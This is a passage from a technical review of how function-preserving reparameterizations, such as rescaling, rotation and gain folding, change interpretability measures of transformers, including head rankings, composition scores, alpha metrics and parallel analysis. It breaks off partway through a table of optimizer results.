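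Both rotary layouts are valid, and Hugging Face's conversion script reorders the query and key coordinates to convert from one to the other. Errors come from combining weights in one layout with code or analysis written for the other. The plain QK matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ is not affected, because the reordering applies equally to queries and keys, so it cancels. But anyone who assumes the wrong layout when measuring how much a head uses each rotary frequency will combine coordinates that rotate at different speeds.

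GPT-2's layout can cause silent errors. In the smallest GPT-2, the MLP's input matrix has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so code that expects the transpose usually fails at once. The attention output matrix is 768 by 768, so the code runs with either the matrix or its transpose. Transposing it leaves its size and singular values unchanged but swaps its input and output directions. The file also stores each layer's query, key and value matrices side by side in one block, which the analyst has to split in the right order. TransformerLens stores its matrices with inputs as rows, the opposite of PyTorch's convention, so moving weights between the two can cause the same confusion.

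### An attribution error in OLMo-3

Folding gains into the next matrix does not work if the normalization comes after the block. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the OLMo 2 language models' attention step as h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), and the MLP step has the same form. The preceding OLMo version used x + Attention(LN(x)). In OLMo 2, the gain scales a block's output before it is added to the residual stream. The gain cannot be folded back into the block's output matrix, because the normalization's division comes between them. It cannot be folded forward into the next layer either, because the stream by then also contains what other blocks have written. The old TransformerLens loader therefore turns off folding for OLMo 2.

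*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an error that this design caused in a study of how OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. The study used a refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations when it refuses and when it complies. It added up how much the embedding, every attention head and every MLP wrote along this direction, then divided the sum by the residual stream's component along the same direction at the layer under study. The ratio should have been 1, because the stream is the sum of these writes, but it was 3.05.

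The calculation used each head's raw output, as one would for a model that normalizes before the block. But OLMo-3 applies RMSNorm to the sum of the heads' outputs before adding it to the residual stream. The raw outputs were larger than the normalized ones, so their sum was about three times too large.

The repair works because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number once its input is known. If y is the block's full raw output at a given token, coordinate i is multiplied by γᵢ / √(mean(y²) + ε), where γᵢ is the stored gain and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying each head's raw output by these numbers gives its exact contribution to the stream, because the contributions still add up to the normalized total. Unlike folding into a weight matrix, this must be done separately for each token because the denominator depends on y.

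A single correction factor would not be enough, as a small example shows. Let head A write (0, 5) and head B write (7, −4), so that y is (7, 1) and its root mean square is 5. With gains of 1 and 0.2 on the two coordinates, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.04. Along the direction (1, 1), the raw contributions are 5 for A and 3 for B. After applying the multipliers, the true contributions are 0.2 for A and 1.24 for B, so the ranking reverses even though both heads are in the same layer.

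With the repair, Reblitz-Richardson's ratio fell from 3.05 to 0.9999, and the MLPs' share of the write rose from 0.23 to 0.384. An error that scaled every component equally would have left the shares unchanged, so this one had also distorted the comparison between components, understating the role of the MLPs. As a check, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the companion paper with the study's main findings, reports a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1, which normalizes before each block and needs no repair. The error did not affect the study's main causal test, because that test swapped activations between matched prompts in the running model and never split the stream into separate contributions.

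The study already checked this ratio, but required only that it be at least 0.90. A lower bound can detect an analysis that leaves out components, because the remaining writes then usually add up to too little. It cannot detect writes that are too large, so the ratio of 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson replaced this check with one that accepts only ratios between 0.90 and 1.10.

The factor of three comes from one model and one direction, and it will differ in other models depending on the size of their raw outputs. The same kind of error can occur in any model that normalizes a block's output. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B as models that normalize both the input and the output of every block. For Gemma 2, the correction also has to use 1 + w as the gain.

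A two-sided check on the total can miss errors that cancel, such as one head's contribution being too large and another's too small. It also tests only the direction onto which the analyst projects the writes. A stricter check compares the summed contributions with each block's actual output, coordinate by coordinate, and needs no extra model runs if the analyst has saved the activations. It still would not detect a constant credited to the wrong head, because moving the constant between heads leaves the sum unchanged.

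## Measures taken from single weight matrices and their gradients

Paired weights, such as a head's query and key matrices or the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, affect the model's output only in combination. Scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so a score computed from one matrix alone can take almost any value. Researchers use such scores to decide which heads to prune, which parts of an adapter matter and which layers have trained well.

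### Gradient norms under rescaling

Suppose we multiply a head's query matrix by c and divide its key matrix by c. As in the worked example, the gradients scale the opposite way, because a change of size δ in the new query matrix has the same effect as a change of size δ/c in the old one. If g_Q and g_K are the sizes of the two gradients before the rescaling, the head's combined gradient norm S afterwards satisfies

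S² = g_Q²/c² + c²g_K².

S reaches its minimum, √(2 g_Q g_K), when c² = g_Q/g_K. It rises smoothly and without limit as c² moves away from g_Q/g_K in either direction.

Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of heads by S without changing the function, as long as each head can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients. Kim chooses a target score for each head, in the desired order, with every target above the largest of the heads' minimum scores. Since S takes every value from its minimum upwards, some c brings each head to its target. With grouped-query attention, the theorem applies to the groups of heads that share a key matrix, not to single heads.

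Take the two width-one heads from the earlier example, at x = y = 1. The head with weights 2 and 3 has gradients of 3 and 2, so S is 3.6. The head with weights 4 and 4 has gradients of 4 and 4, so S is 5.7 and it ranks first. If we use c = 3.47 for the first head and c = 1.28 for the second, their scores become 7 and 6 and the first head ranks higher, even though the products of their weights are still 6 and 16.

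Kim also applied this construction to DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the gradient ranking of the 12 heads in one layer, and no logit changed by more than 0.00001.

The theorem concerns gradients with respect to weights. Many attribution methods use gradients with respect to the model's input, which depend only on the function the model computes, so rescaling doesn't change them. Another common way to score a head is to multiply its output by a mask variable and take the derivative with respect to that variable. Rescaling doesn't change this score either, because it leaves the head's output unchanged.

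### How far rescaling moves real rankings

Kim measured the effect in 66 audits of DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA classifiers fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In each audit, Kim rescaled either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs in one layer, using a different factor between 0.125 and 10 for each of the layer's 12 heads. After checking that the predictions had not changed, Kim ranked the heads by gradient norm on 128 validation examples and compared the top three before and after rescaling.

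In the median audit, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three, which is also the median overlap between two random picks of three heads from 12. In a separate series of audits on DistilBERT with the same range of factors, however, the average overlap was 0.51, about twice the 0.25 expected from random picks.

To test how much such disagreements can matter, Kim rescaled every layer of a model, ranked all its heads together and removed the lowest 15 percent. The largest difference in 14 such comparisons was for an ELECTRA model that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy. The original and rescaled versions made the same predictions before pruning. Pruning removed 22 of the 144 heads from each version, and 18 of those were the same in both. Accuracy was then 50.92% for the original version, close to guessing, and 94.84% for the rescaled one.

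Only pruning by the ranking from the untouched checkpoint ruined the model. It removed all the heads in the final layer, whereas pruning by the ranking from the rescaled version happened to keep two of them. This case shows that the ranking depends on coordinates and that raw gradient norms were a poor guide to which heads this model could do without. Making a score invariant removes the dependence on coordinates but doesn't by itself make the score a better guide to which heads to prune.

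For RoBERTa on the same film-review task, rescaling changed which heads the ranking selected for removal, but the accuracies after removal differed by at most one percentage point.

Language models gave similar results. In one layer of GPT-2-medium, rescaling replaced all three of the lowest-ranked heads. Removing the original three raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 46.75 to 46.92, while removing the new three raised it to 50.09. Kim also rescaled the up and down weights of SwiGLU neurons in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and only about 35 percent of the top 128 neurons in a layer stayed in the top 128.

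### The imbalance in public checkpoints

Researchers don't normally rescale a model's heads before studying it, so Kim measured how unequal the paired matrices are without rescaling in eight public checkpoints. The norms of a head's query and key matrices differed by at most a factor of 1.19, and those of its value and output matrices by at most 1.43. Rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would make all the pairs equal. In theory, the norms should be roughly equal, because training in very small steps preserves the difference between the squared norms of the two matrices, so pairs that start out small and balanced tend to stay balanced.

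These natural imbalances are much smaller than the rescalings in the main audits, and smaller than even the mildest ones Kim tried, which ranged from 0.5 to 2. Those mild rescalings still reduced the average top-three overlap to 0.79 on DistilBERT and produced a 17.9-point accuracy gap when Kim pruned RoBERTa on a paraphrase-detection task.

Another of Kim's experiments suggests that the imbalance left by training matters little, which gives the objection some support for untouched checkpoints. Kim removed 28 of the 144 heads in this RoBERTa model over four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time. Removing the lowest-ranked heads left accuracy at 89.22% when the ranking came from the original checkpoint and 88.24% when it came from a version with equal norms. Removing the highest-ranked heads left accuracy at 68.63% with either ranking, compared with 82.11% when the ranking came from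 a strongly rescaled version.

It has less force for checkpoints processed by a compression tool, because someone may have chosen the scales of their paired weights to reduce rounding error. Equal norms also fix only one number per pair, while the matrix G inside a head of width 64 has 4,096 entries. G can still stretch some query coordinates and shrink others when the two matrices have equal norms.

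### The parts of a LoRA adapter

In a LoRA adapter of rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows. Some methods pair each column of B with the matching row of A, often called a rank coordinate, and rank these pairs to decide which to keep. For any invertible r-by-r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged.

Kim first tested the mildest form of this freedom, which scales each part separately, on three trained rank-16 adapters for DistilBERT and three trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa. Of the 12 parts with the largest gradients in each adapter, a median of 42 percent stayed in the top 12 after rescaling for DistilBERT and 33 percent for RoBERTa. These overlaps are far above chance, because each adapter had around 300 or 400 parts.

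Kim then pruned the lowest-ranked quarter of the parts before and after rescaling. Only 40 to 46 percent of the parts pruned under either ranking were pruned under both. But the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 points for DistilBERT and zero for RoBERTa. Many parts were evidently dispensable, so accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that a ranking identifies the important ones.

A matrix G that mixes the parts has a more serious effect because it changes the parts themselves. Let A and B both be the two-by-two identity matrix, so BA is too. Deleting the first part removes a 1 from the top left corner of the product. Now let G have rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The product is still the identity, but its first part now has rows (1, −10) and (0, 0), and its second has rows (0, 10) and (0, 1). Deleting the first part now changes the product by 10.05 instead of 1, measured as the square root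 of the sum of squared entries.

Kim proves that this change can take any value from the smallest nonzero singular value of BA upwards, for adapters of rank two or more whose matrices have full rank. A claim that a particular rank coordinate matters therefore needs a stated basis. The singular value decomposition of BA provides one, since it depends only on the product and orders its directions by strength. It is unique up to signs when the singular values are all different.

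### Gradient scores that survive rescaling

The most direct fix is to remove a head and measure how much the model's output changes. This ablation score requires one extra model run per head, and it gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. It can still depend on how the weights were processed. Folding the value biases moves a constant out of each head's output, so zeroing that output afterwards removes less.

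Multiplying the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient takes less compute. The factors c and 1/c cancel, as they did in the worked example, and the top three again stayed the same in every audit. The cancellation fails when G mixes coordinates. For example, the matrix G with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) can enlarge both the weights and their gradient, because the gradient transforms with the inverse transpose of G, whose entries are equally large in magnitude.

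Balancing rescales each query-key pair to a standard form before any gradients are taken. It multiplies the query matrix by the square root of ‖W_K‖/‖W_Q‖ and divides the key matrix by the same number, which gives them equal norms. A head with weights 2 and 3 and a head with weights 20 and 0.3 both end up with two weights of √6, so any later measurement gives the same result for both heads. Like the previous repair, balancing corrects for only one scale factor per pair. In Kim's 14 whole-model comparisons, it made the two versions lose exactly the same heads, although losing those heads could still hurt accuracy.

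To remove the dependence on G altogether, one can measure how the loss responds to the product itself. For the worked example, the slope of the score with respect to the product of the two weights is 1, whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3. Kim extends this to matrices with a score I for any product BA whose factors have full rank. If D_A and D_B are the gradients in A and B, and C = D_A Aᵀ, then

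I² = tr((BᵀB)⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹D_BᵀD_B) − tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹Cᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹C),

where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term covers changes to the product that A can make, the second covers those that B can make, and the third subtracts the overlap. In the worked example each term equals 1, so I = √(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. In general, I is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to BA, counting only changes that keep the rank of BA the same. It needs just the ordinary gradients and the inverses of two small r-by-r matrices.

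This score gives one number for a whole head or adapter. It does not score the separate rank coordinates, because what those are depends on G. It works for value-output pairs in any of the architectures described so far, but not for query-key pairs with RoPE, because there the loss depends on more than their plain product.

### The composition score

Researchers also use weights to estimate which heads pass information to which. The usual measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. It starts from the OV matrix of the earlier head and the QK or OV matrix of the later one, so the choice of G inside either head has no effect on it. For a connection through the later head's queries, the score is

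‖W_OV W_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score for a connection through the keys uses the transpose of W_QK, and the one for a connection through the values uses the later head's W_OV. All of these scores lie between 0 and 1. If the earlier head wrote in random directions, the square of the score would average one divided by the stream's width, which for GPT-2-small corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

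The simpler score, which multiplies the earlier head's W_O directly by the later head's W_Q, is not invariant even when divided by their norms, because W_O and W_Q are single factors and G can stretch their coordinates unequally.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, test both scores against a third, the Projection Kernel. It compares the set of directions the earlier head can write to with the set the later head can read from, and ignores how strongly each head uses them. To compute it, one finds the pair of directions, one from each set, with the smallest angle θ between them, then the next-closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is the sum of cos²θ over all the pairs. Two heads of width 64 score 64 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

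| Rewriting or processing | Composition score | Direct score from W_O and W_Q | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any allowed G inside a head | Same | Changes | Same |
| Rotation of the whole residual stream | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling everything written to the stream | Same | Same | Same |
| Reordering heads | Same after relabelling | Same after relabelling | Same after relabelling |
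| Folding unequal gains into the reading matrices | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Centring the writing matrices | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The last two rows describe what can happen in general, and particular weights may be unaffected.

Yamagiwa and colleagues criticize the composition score for another reason. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices leaves their product unchanged but can change the norms in the denominator. This objection is weaker than it looks, because in a transformer with normalization most such insertions would alter the model's behaviour, and the rotations that preserve the behaviour also leave the composition score unchanged. The same objection would apply to the Projection Kernel, because stretching or skewing the stream changes the angles between directions.

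In models with RoPE, both measures leave out part of the attention computation. The plain QK matrix gives the attention score only for a token attending to its own position. The Projection Kernel doesn't multiply queries by keys, so it can show that a later head reads an earlier head's output, but not the distances at which this affects attention.

### Where the two scores disagree

The composition score gives more weight to directions that the heads use strongly. Suppose an earlier head writes along direction 1 with strength 3 and along direction 2 with strength 1. Later head A reads direction 1 with strength 3 and an unrelated direction 3 with strength 1. Later head B reads direction 1 with strength 1 and direction 2 with strength 3. The Projection Kernel is 1 for A and 2 for B, because B shares both of the earlier head's directions. The composition score is 0.9 for A and 0.42 for B, because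 A reads most strongly from the direction that the earlier head writes along most strongly.

Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2-small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.89 for connections through queries, 0.84 through keys and 0.87 through values. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, the correlations fell to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection itself, because keeping pairs that score high on either measure weakens the correlation between the two. The drop still matters in practice because researchers usually look only at the strongest connections.

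Yamagiwa and colleagues then repeated the analysis on weights with the normalization gains folded in and the matrices centred. For each measure, they listed the top 20 connections of each of the three types before and after this processing. Of the 60 original connections, 57 stayed on the list under the Projection Kernel and 16 under the composition score, including only one of the latter's 20 query connections.

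A list of top connections from the composition score therefore means little unless its author says which weights they used. Repeating an older analysis may also take an extra step, because TransformerLens removed its old loader in version 4 (September 2026), as Yamagiwa and colleagues note.

The processed weights are the better choice here because the later head reads the stream only after the gains have scaled it. The Projection Kernel's stability in GPT-2-small is useful but not guaranteed in other models, since sufficiently unequal gains would substantially rotate a head's reading directions.

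The Projection Kernel also did better at finding heads with known functions. The test used a well-studied task in which GPT-2-small has to work out which of two people receives something. Of the model's 144 heads, 36 have known roles in this task. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored how early these 36 appeared by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one roughly 0.25. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395, the direct score 0.303 and the composition score 0.265. For connections through values, two other similarity measures beat all three.

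These comparisons used the stored GPT-2 weights, so the composition scores left out the gains. The direct score did better than the composition score, even though only the direct score depends on an arbitrary G. It also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Training evidently leaves useful information in the separate matrices, so the direct score can be informative for weights as training left them. However, rewriting the weights could still change the score's ranking without changing any head's behaviour.

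### The case for keeping the strengths

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) argues for weighting directions by their singular values, which measure how strongly a head writes to or reads from each direction. The paper extends the composition score to every part of a model that writes to or reads from the stream, including single MLP neurons and the embedding matrices. The squared score is a weighted average of cos²θ over all pairs of a writing direction and a reading direction, where θ is the angle between the two. Each pair's weight is the share of the writer's squared strength in the writing direction times the share of the reader's squared strength in the reading direction.

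For two neurons with one direction each, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between those directions, so rescaling a neuron or flipping its sign doesn't change it. Wang also derives the exact mean and variance of the squared score when one side's directions are random, which can be used to measure how far a given pair is from chance.

Wang computed these scores for seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs had scores far from chance. In some of these pairs, the later head reads the earlier head's directions much more than chance would predict, and in others much less. The method recovered known induction circuits, which let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, without using prior knowledge of which heads form them. Wang also sorted heads into groups by their scores. One group held all five known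 induction heads, and disabling that group removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from its context.

Wang then combined the scores of all the heads to find two directions in the residual stream that matter for induction. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 percent of the induction ability in six models. This is stronger evidence than a match with labelled heads because it comes from interventions on running models. It shows that a strength-weighted score can find connections that matter, but not that the Projection Kernel would have missed them.

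Keeping the strengths can also make a measure less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The Projection Kernel counts a direction of strength 0.001 as much as one of strength 3. If the weights change by about 0.001, the weak direction can turn by a large angle, which may change the Projection Kernel noticeably while the composition score hardly changes. This matters in practice for GPT-2-small, where Yamagiwa and colleagues found that some heads, particularly in their output matrices, concentrate their strength in noticeably fewer than 64 directions.

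Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the weighting also has a weakness. A matrix's Frobenius norm describes how much it amplifies inputs spread evenly over all directions, but a transformer's activations are not spread that way. A head may read strongly from a direction that the residual stream rarely uses. Neither measure can detect this from the weights alone, so a connection on either list is a candidate to test in the running model.

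### Sharpness and the shape of weight spectra

Some researchers believed that a network generalizes better to new data if training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh and colleagues undermined this popular measure in 2017 by showing that rescaling the weights can greatly change flatness without changing the function the network computes.

Rescaling a model's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing the function it computes. For example, the loss (w₁w₂ − 6)² is zero for the weights 2 and 3 and also for 20 and 0.3. Its maximum curvature at these points is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 26 for the first pair and about 800 for the second, so the second model appears 31 times sharper. Researchers responded by developing sharpness measures invariant to rescaling, such as relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm.

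*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a family of measures of how well a layer has trained, all computed from its weights alone. The best known is alpha, the exponent of a power law fitted to the distribution of a weight matrix's squared singular values. According to the theory behind it, well-trained layers usually have an alpha between 2 and 6, while lower values indicate overfitting and higher values indicate underfitting. Other researchers have used alpha to choose pruning ratios, learning rates and which layers receive LoRA adapters.

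Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by b and dividing the next by b can make most of the related measures, such as the largest squared singular value, arbitrarily large or small. Alpha does not change because it depends only on ratios between singular values, where b cancels out.

Other exact symmetries do change alpha. In a ReLU layer, each neuron can be rescaled by its own factor, and unequal factors change the ratios between singular values. For example, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by ten changes the squared singular values of a 2×2 identity matrix from 1 and 1 to 1 and 100. In an attention head whose value matrix W_V has full rank, some choice of G gives W_V G any set of positive singular values, and applying the inverse of G to W_O keeps the head's output the same. What the head does therefore doesn't determine the alpha of its value matrix. In GELU layers, the listed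 symmetries only reorder neurons, which leaves alpha unchanged.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. They then either reset one layer to its values before training or gave it new random values. They call these changes functionally preserving reparameterizations when the network stays accurate, but the changes are not exact symmetries. Resetting any one of three middle layers reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points and changed the prediction for 3 to 4% of test images. Giving any layer new random values reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

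Resetting a layer produced a similar range of alpha values to re-randomizing it, with many far above 6, despite the large difference in accuracy. In larger models, re-randomizing a layer often does little damage. When the same researchers re-randomized one layer at a time, the rank correlation between the layer's new alpha and the model's performance was −0.04 in GPT-2 and −0.13 in GPT-2-Large.

An alpha in the underfitting range could still be correct for a reset layer, since that layer is untrained. On this view, the model copes because its other layers compensate, and the experiments count against using alpha to predict how much a model depends on a layer, but not against using it to tell whether the layer has trained. However, a small share of 10,000 random, untrained layers also had an alpha between 2 and 6, which slightly weakens this defence.

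An experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues bears more directly on whether good performance requires a good alpha. They trained digit-recognition networks while holding the singular values of every layer fixed, so that alpha could not change. Networks with alpha between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, and between 18 and 20 all reached similar accuracy, with the 18 to 20 group at about 90%. Ordinary training reached 96.8%, and the researchers attribute the gap to the fixed singular values.

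The starting alpha did matter, however, when the singular values were free to change. Networks that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn, while those that started above 6 learned well, and some of them were still above 6 at the end of training. In these small networks, an alpha between 2 and 6 was therefore not necessary for good performance, but some very uneven starting spectra did prevent learning.

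## Measures that depend on the axes of the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream and the weights together does not change the output of an RMSNorm model with folded gains. The rotation preserves the length of every activation vector, the angle between any two, and the variance along each principal component. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a set of vectors varies along them. But the rotation changes the individual coordinates, so it can change any measure that treats coordinates one at a time.

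### A vector turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a residual stream of width two holds the vector (4, 0) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 0.5). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 2.83) and (0.35, 1.06).

| Measure | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Length of the vector | 4 | 4 |
| Nonzero coordinates | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 5.66 |
| Largest coordinate | The first | Tie |
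| Coordinates above a threshold of 3 | The first | None |
| Kurtosis | 2 | 1 |

Kurtosis measures how much a few large values dominate the rest. In the table, it is the mean of the coordinates' fourth powers divided by the square of their mean square. According to *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), it ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the width of the stream, when one coordinate dominates. The rotation therefore takes this vector's kurtosis from one extreme to the other.

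If the gains are stored separately, the only possible rotations are signed permutations, which would change only the numbering in the table as long as the threshold ignores sign. But folding the gains into the weights first makes other rotations possible. Together, these two steps can turn a model with a few very large coordinates into one with none, without changing its outputs. Rotating the stream does not affect the activations of MLP neurons.

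### Shuffling one coordinate at a time

Some measures depend on the axes less obviously, because they compare an invariant quantity with a reference that is not invariant. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studies one of these, a version of parallel analysis. Statisticians have used parallel analysis since the 1960s to decide how many principal components of a dataset to keep. For a set of activation vectors, one per token, it works as follows:

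1. Compute the variance along each principal component.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate among the tokens, independently of the other coordinates. Each coordinate keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
3. Compute the component variances of the shuffled data. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile for each component as its cutoff.
4. Starting from the largest component, count how many exceed their cutoffs, and stop at the first that doesn't.

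Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row for each of n tokens and the mean of each column subtracted. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/n are the variances of the principal components. A rotation R turns X into XR and S into RᵀSR, which has the same eigenvalues, so rotating the axes doesn't change these variances.

Shuffling the values within each column leaves the diagonal entries of S unchanged, because each is the mean square of one column. Each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two columns, which averages to zero over many independent shuffles because the columns have mean zero. The average covariance of the shuffled data is therefore diag(S), which is S with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. After the rotation, it is diag(RᵀSR), which generally has different eigenvalues.

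For example, suppose 100 tokens all lie along the first axis of a two-dimensional stream, with variance 8. Shuffling the first coordinate only reorders the tokens, and the second coordinate is always zero, so the largest variance of the shuffled data is always 8, the same as in the original data. The component's variance does not exceed its cutoff, so the count is zero.

After a rotation by 45 degrees, the points still form the same straight line, but each coordinate has variance 4. Shuffling now breaks the link between the coordinates, and the largest variance of the shuffled data has a 95th percentile of about 4.8. The largest variance of the unshuffled data is still 8, so the count is one.

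In general, the largest diagonal entry can range from the average variance per coordinate, if the rotation spreads the variance evenly, to the variance of the top component, if one axis points along it. Karasan uses these two extremes to prove a lower bound on how much the count must vary over all rotations. This conservative bound guarantees that some rotation changes the count for 15.2 percent of 1,200 real text passages, but it doesn't show whether any rotation does so for the rest.

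LayerNorm models have the same problem, although their rotations must leave the all-ones vector fixed. A permitted rotation can turn (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), because the two vectors have the same length and sum. With at least 40 tokens and a 95 percent cutoff, the count is zero for data along the first vector and one for data along the second.

A better way of shuffling would not help. Karasan proves that no procedure that builds its reference from the activations alone can meet all three requirements: keep exactly the same values in every coordinate, rotate its reference whenever the data rotate, and remove the correlations between coordinates. A rotation can bring any direction onto the first axis, so a procedure that meets the first two requirements must preserve the values along every direction, not only along the axes. Those values determine the whole distribution of points,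 so the correlations remain.

No procedure covered by the theorem can be consistent under rotation, keep the original values and remove the correlations all at once. Shuffling each coordinate separately is not consistent under rotation. Shuffling whole tokens is consistent under rotation and keeps the original values, but it leaves the correlations in place. Random Gaussian data with the same total variance are consistent under rotation and have no correlations, but they don't keep the original values. The theorem assumes that all rotations are allowed, so it applies to RMSNorm models but not LayerNorm ones. It also does not rule out procedures that use outside data.

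### From component counts to decisions

Karasan tested the practical effect on a pipeline that detects whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline takes the model's activations on the passage, scales each coordinate to the same variance and uses parallel analysis to choose how many components to keep. It then computes how much of the answer's activations lies in the space spanned by the kept components. If this score exceeds a threshold, the pipeline classifies the passage as containing the evidence.

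The experiment used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm. The questions came from three datasets: one on financial filings, one on scientific papers, and one whose questions draw on several documents. Each question had one passage with the evidence and one without. For each model and dataset, Karasan used 20 questions to set the threshold and another 50 to test it, which gives 100 test passages. Karasan applied five random rotations to each model, which gives 75 comparisons across all models and datasets. The rotated models produced the same tokens as the originals, and their logits differed by less than one part in 10,000.

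| Share that changed after rotation | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Component count of a passage | 0.79 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Decision about a passage | 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.44 |
| Which of a question's two passages scored higher | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

The median change in component count was 2, from original counts of around 39, and the largest was 12. The changed decisions matter more, because in the median comparison about a quarter of the pipeline's decisions depended on the choice of coordinates, which doesn't affect the model's output.

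Parallel analysis uses random shuffles, so they could have caused part of the change. Karasan reran it with new shuffles and no rotation on 1,200 passages from the four RMSNorm models. Only 74 counts changed, and no decisions did. Using 200 shuffles instead of 50 didn't make the counts more stable under rotation.

Another possible cause is scaling each coordinate to the same variance, which also depends on the axes. Karasan therefore removed the scaling and only subtracted the mean, which keeps the observed component variances the same before and after rotation. With the same random seed and one fixed rotation per model, 1,141 of the 1,200 counts still changed. Only the shuffled reference could have caused this, as the derivation predicts.

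The changed decisions are harder to explain. In the full pipeline, scaling gives every coordinate the same variance, so the average covariance of the shuffled data is the same in all coordinates. The counts still changed, and Karasan doesn't separate the possible causes. Scaling also changes the components' directions, so decisions could change even where the count stays the same. Part of the effect may be a general shift in scores, since rotation reversed the order of a question's two passages much less often than it changed decisions. Resetting the threshold after each rotation might then prevent some of the changes, but the experiment kept the original threshold.

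Karasan also tried two scores that don't depend on the axes. One keeps enough components to cover 90 percent of the variance, and the other keeps all of them but gives less weight to the weaker ones. Rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. The chance that a passage with evidence outscored one without was 0.697 for the first and 0.712 for the second, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis, so removing the dependence on axes barely changed accuracy. None of the scores was a strong detector, and the probability the model gave to the answer did nearly as well, at 0.689.

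### Outlier coordinates and the optimizer

Models are not trained in randomly chosen coordinates, and there is strong evidence that the axes of a trained model are special. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates for every input. Tim Dettmers found some that were up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, we would expect a large feature to be spread over many coordinates.

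*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause of unusually large coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. The paper measured kurtosis after subtracting the mean. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, so a higher value means that the axes are special. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

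Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations for the outliers. The first was that LayerNorm causes them by having a separate gain for each coordinate, but outliers still appeared with a normalization that has a single gain. The second was that rounding errors favour certain axes, but rotating all the weights of the trained model hardly changed its loss. They also trained models with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well and had no outliers in the stream, but outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared.

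They suspected the optimizer Adam by elimination but did not claim to have proved it. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). Turning the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), and the step is again proportional to (1, 1). Turning this step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). The path of training therefore depends on the coordinates.

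Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *From Attention to Activation* by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimizers. One was their own Adam variant, OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's updates in randomly rotated coordinates and then rotates them back. Most of the models also used a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Softmax | Kurtosis |
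|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared gain | Modified | 140.0 |
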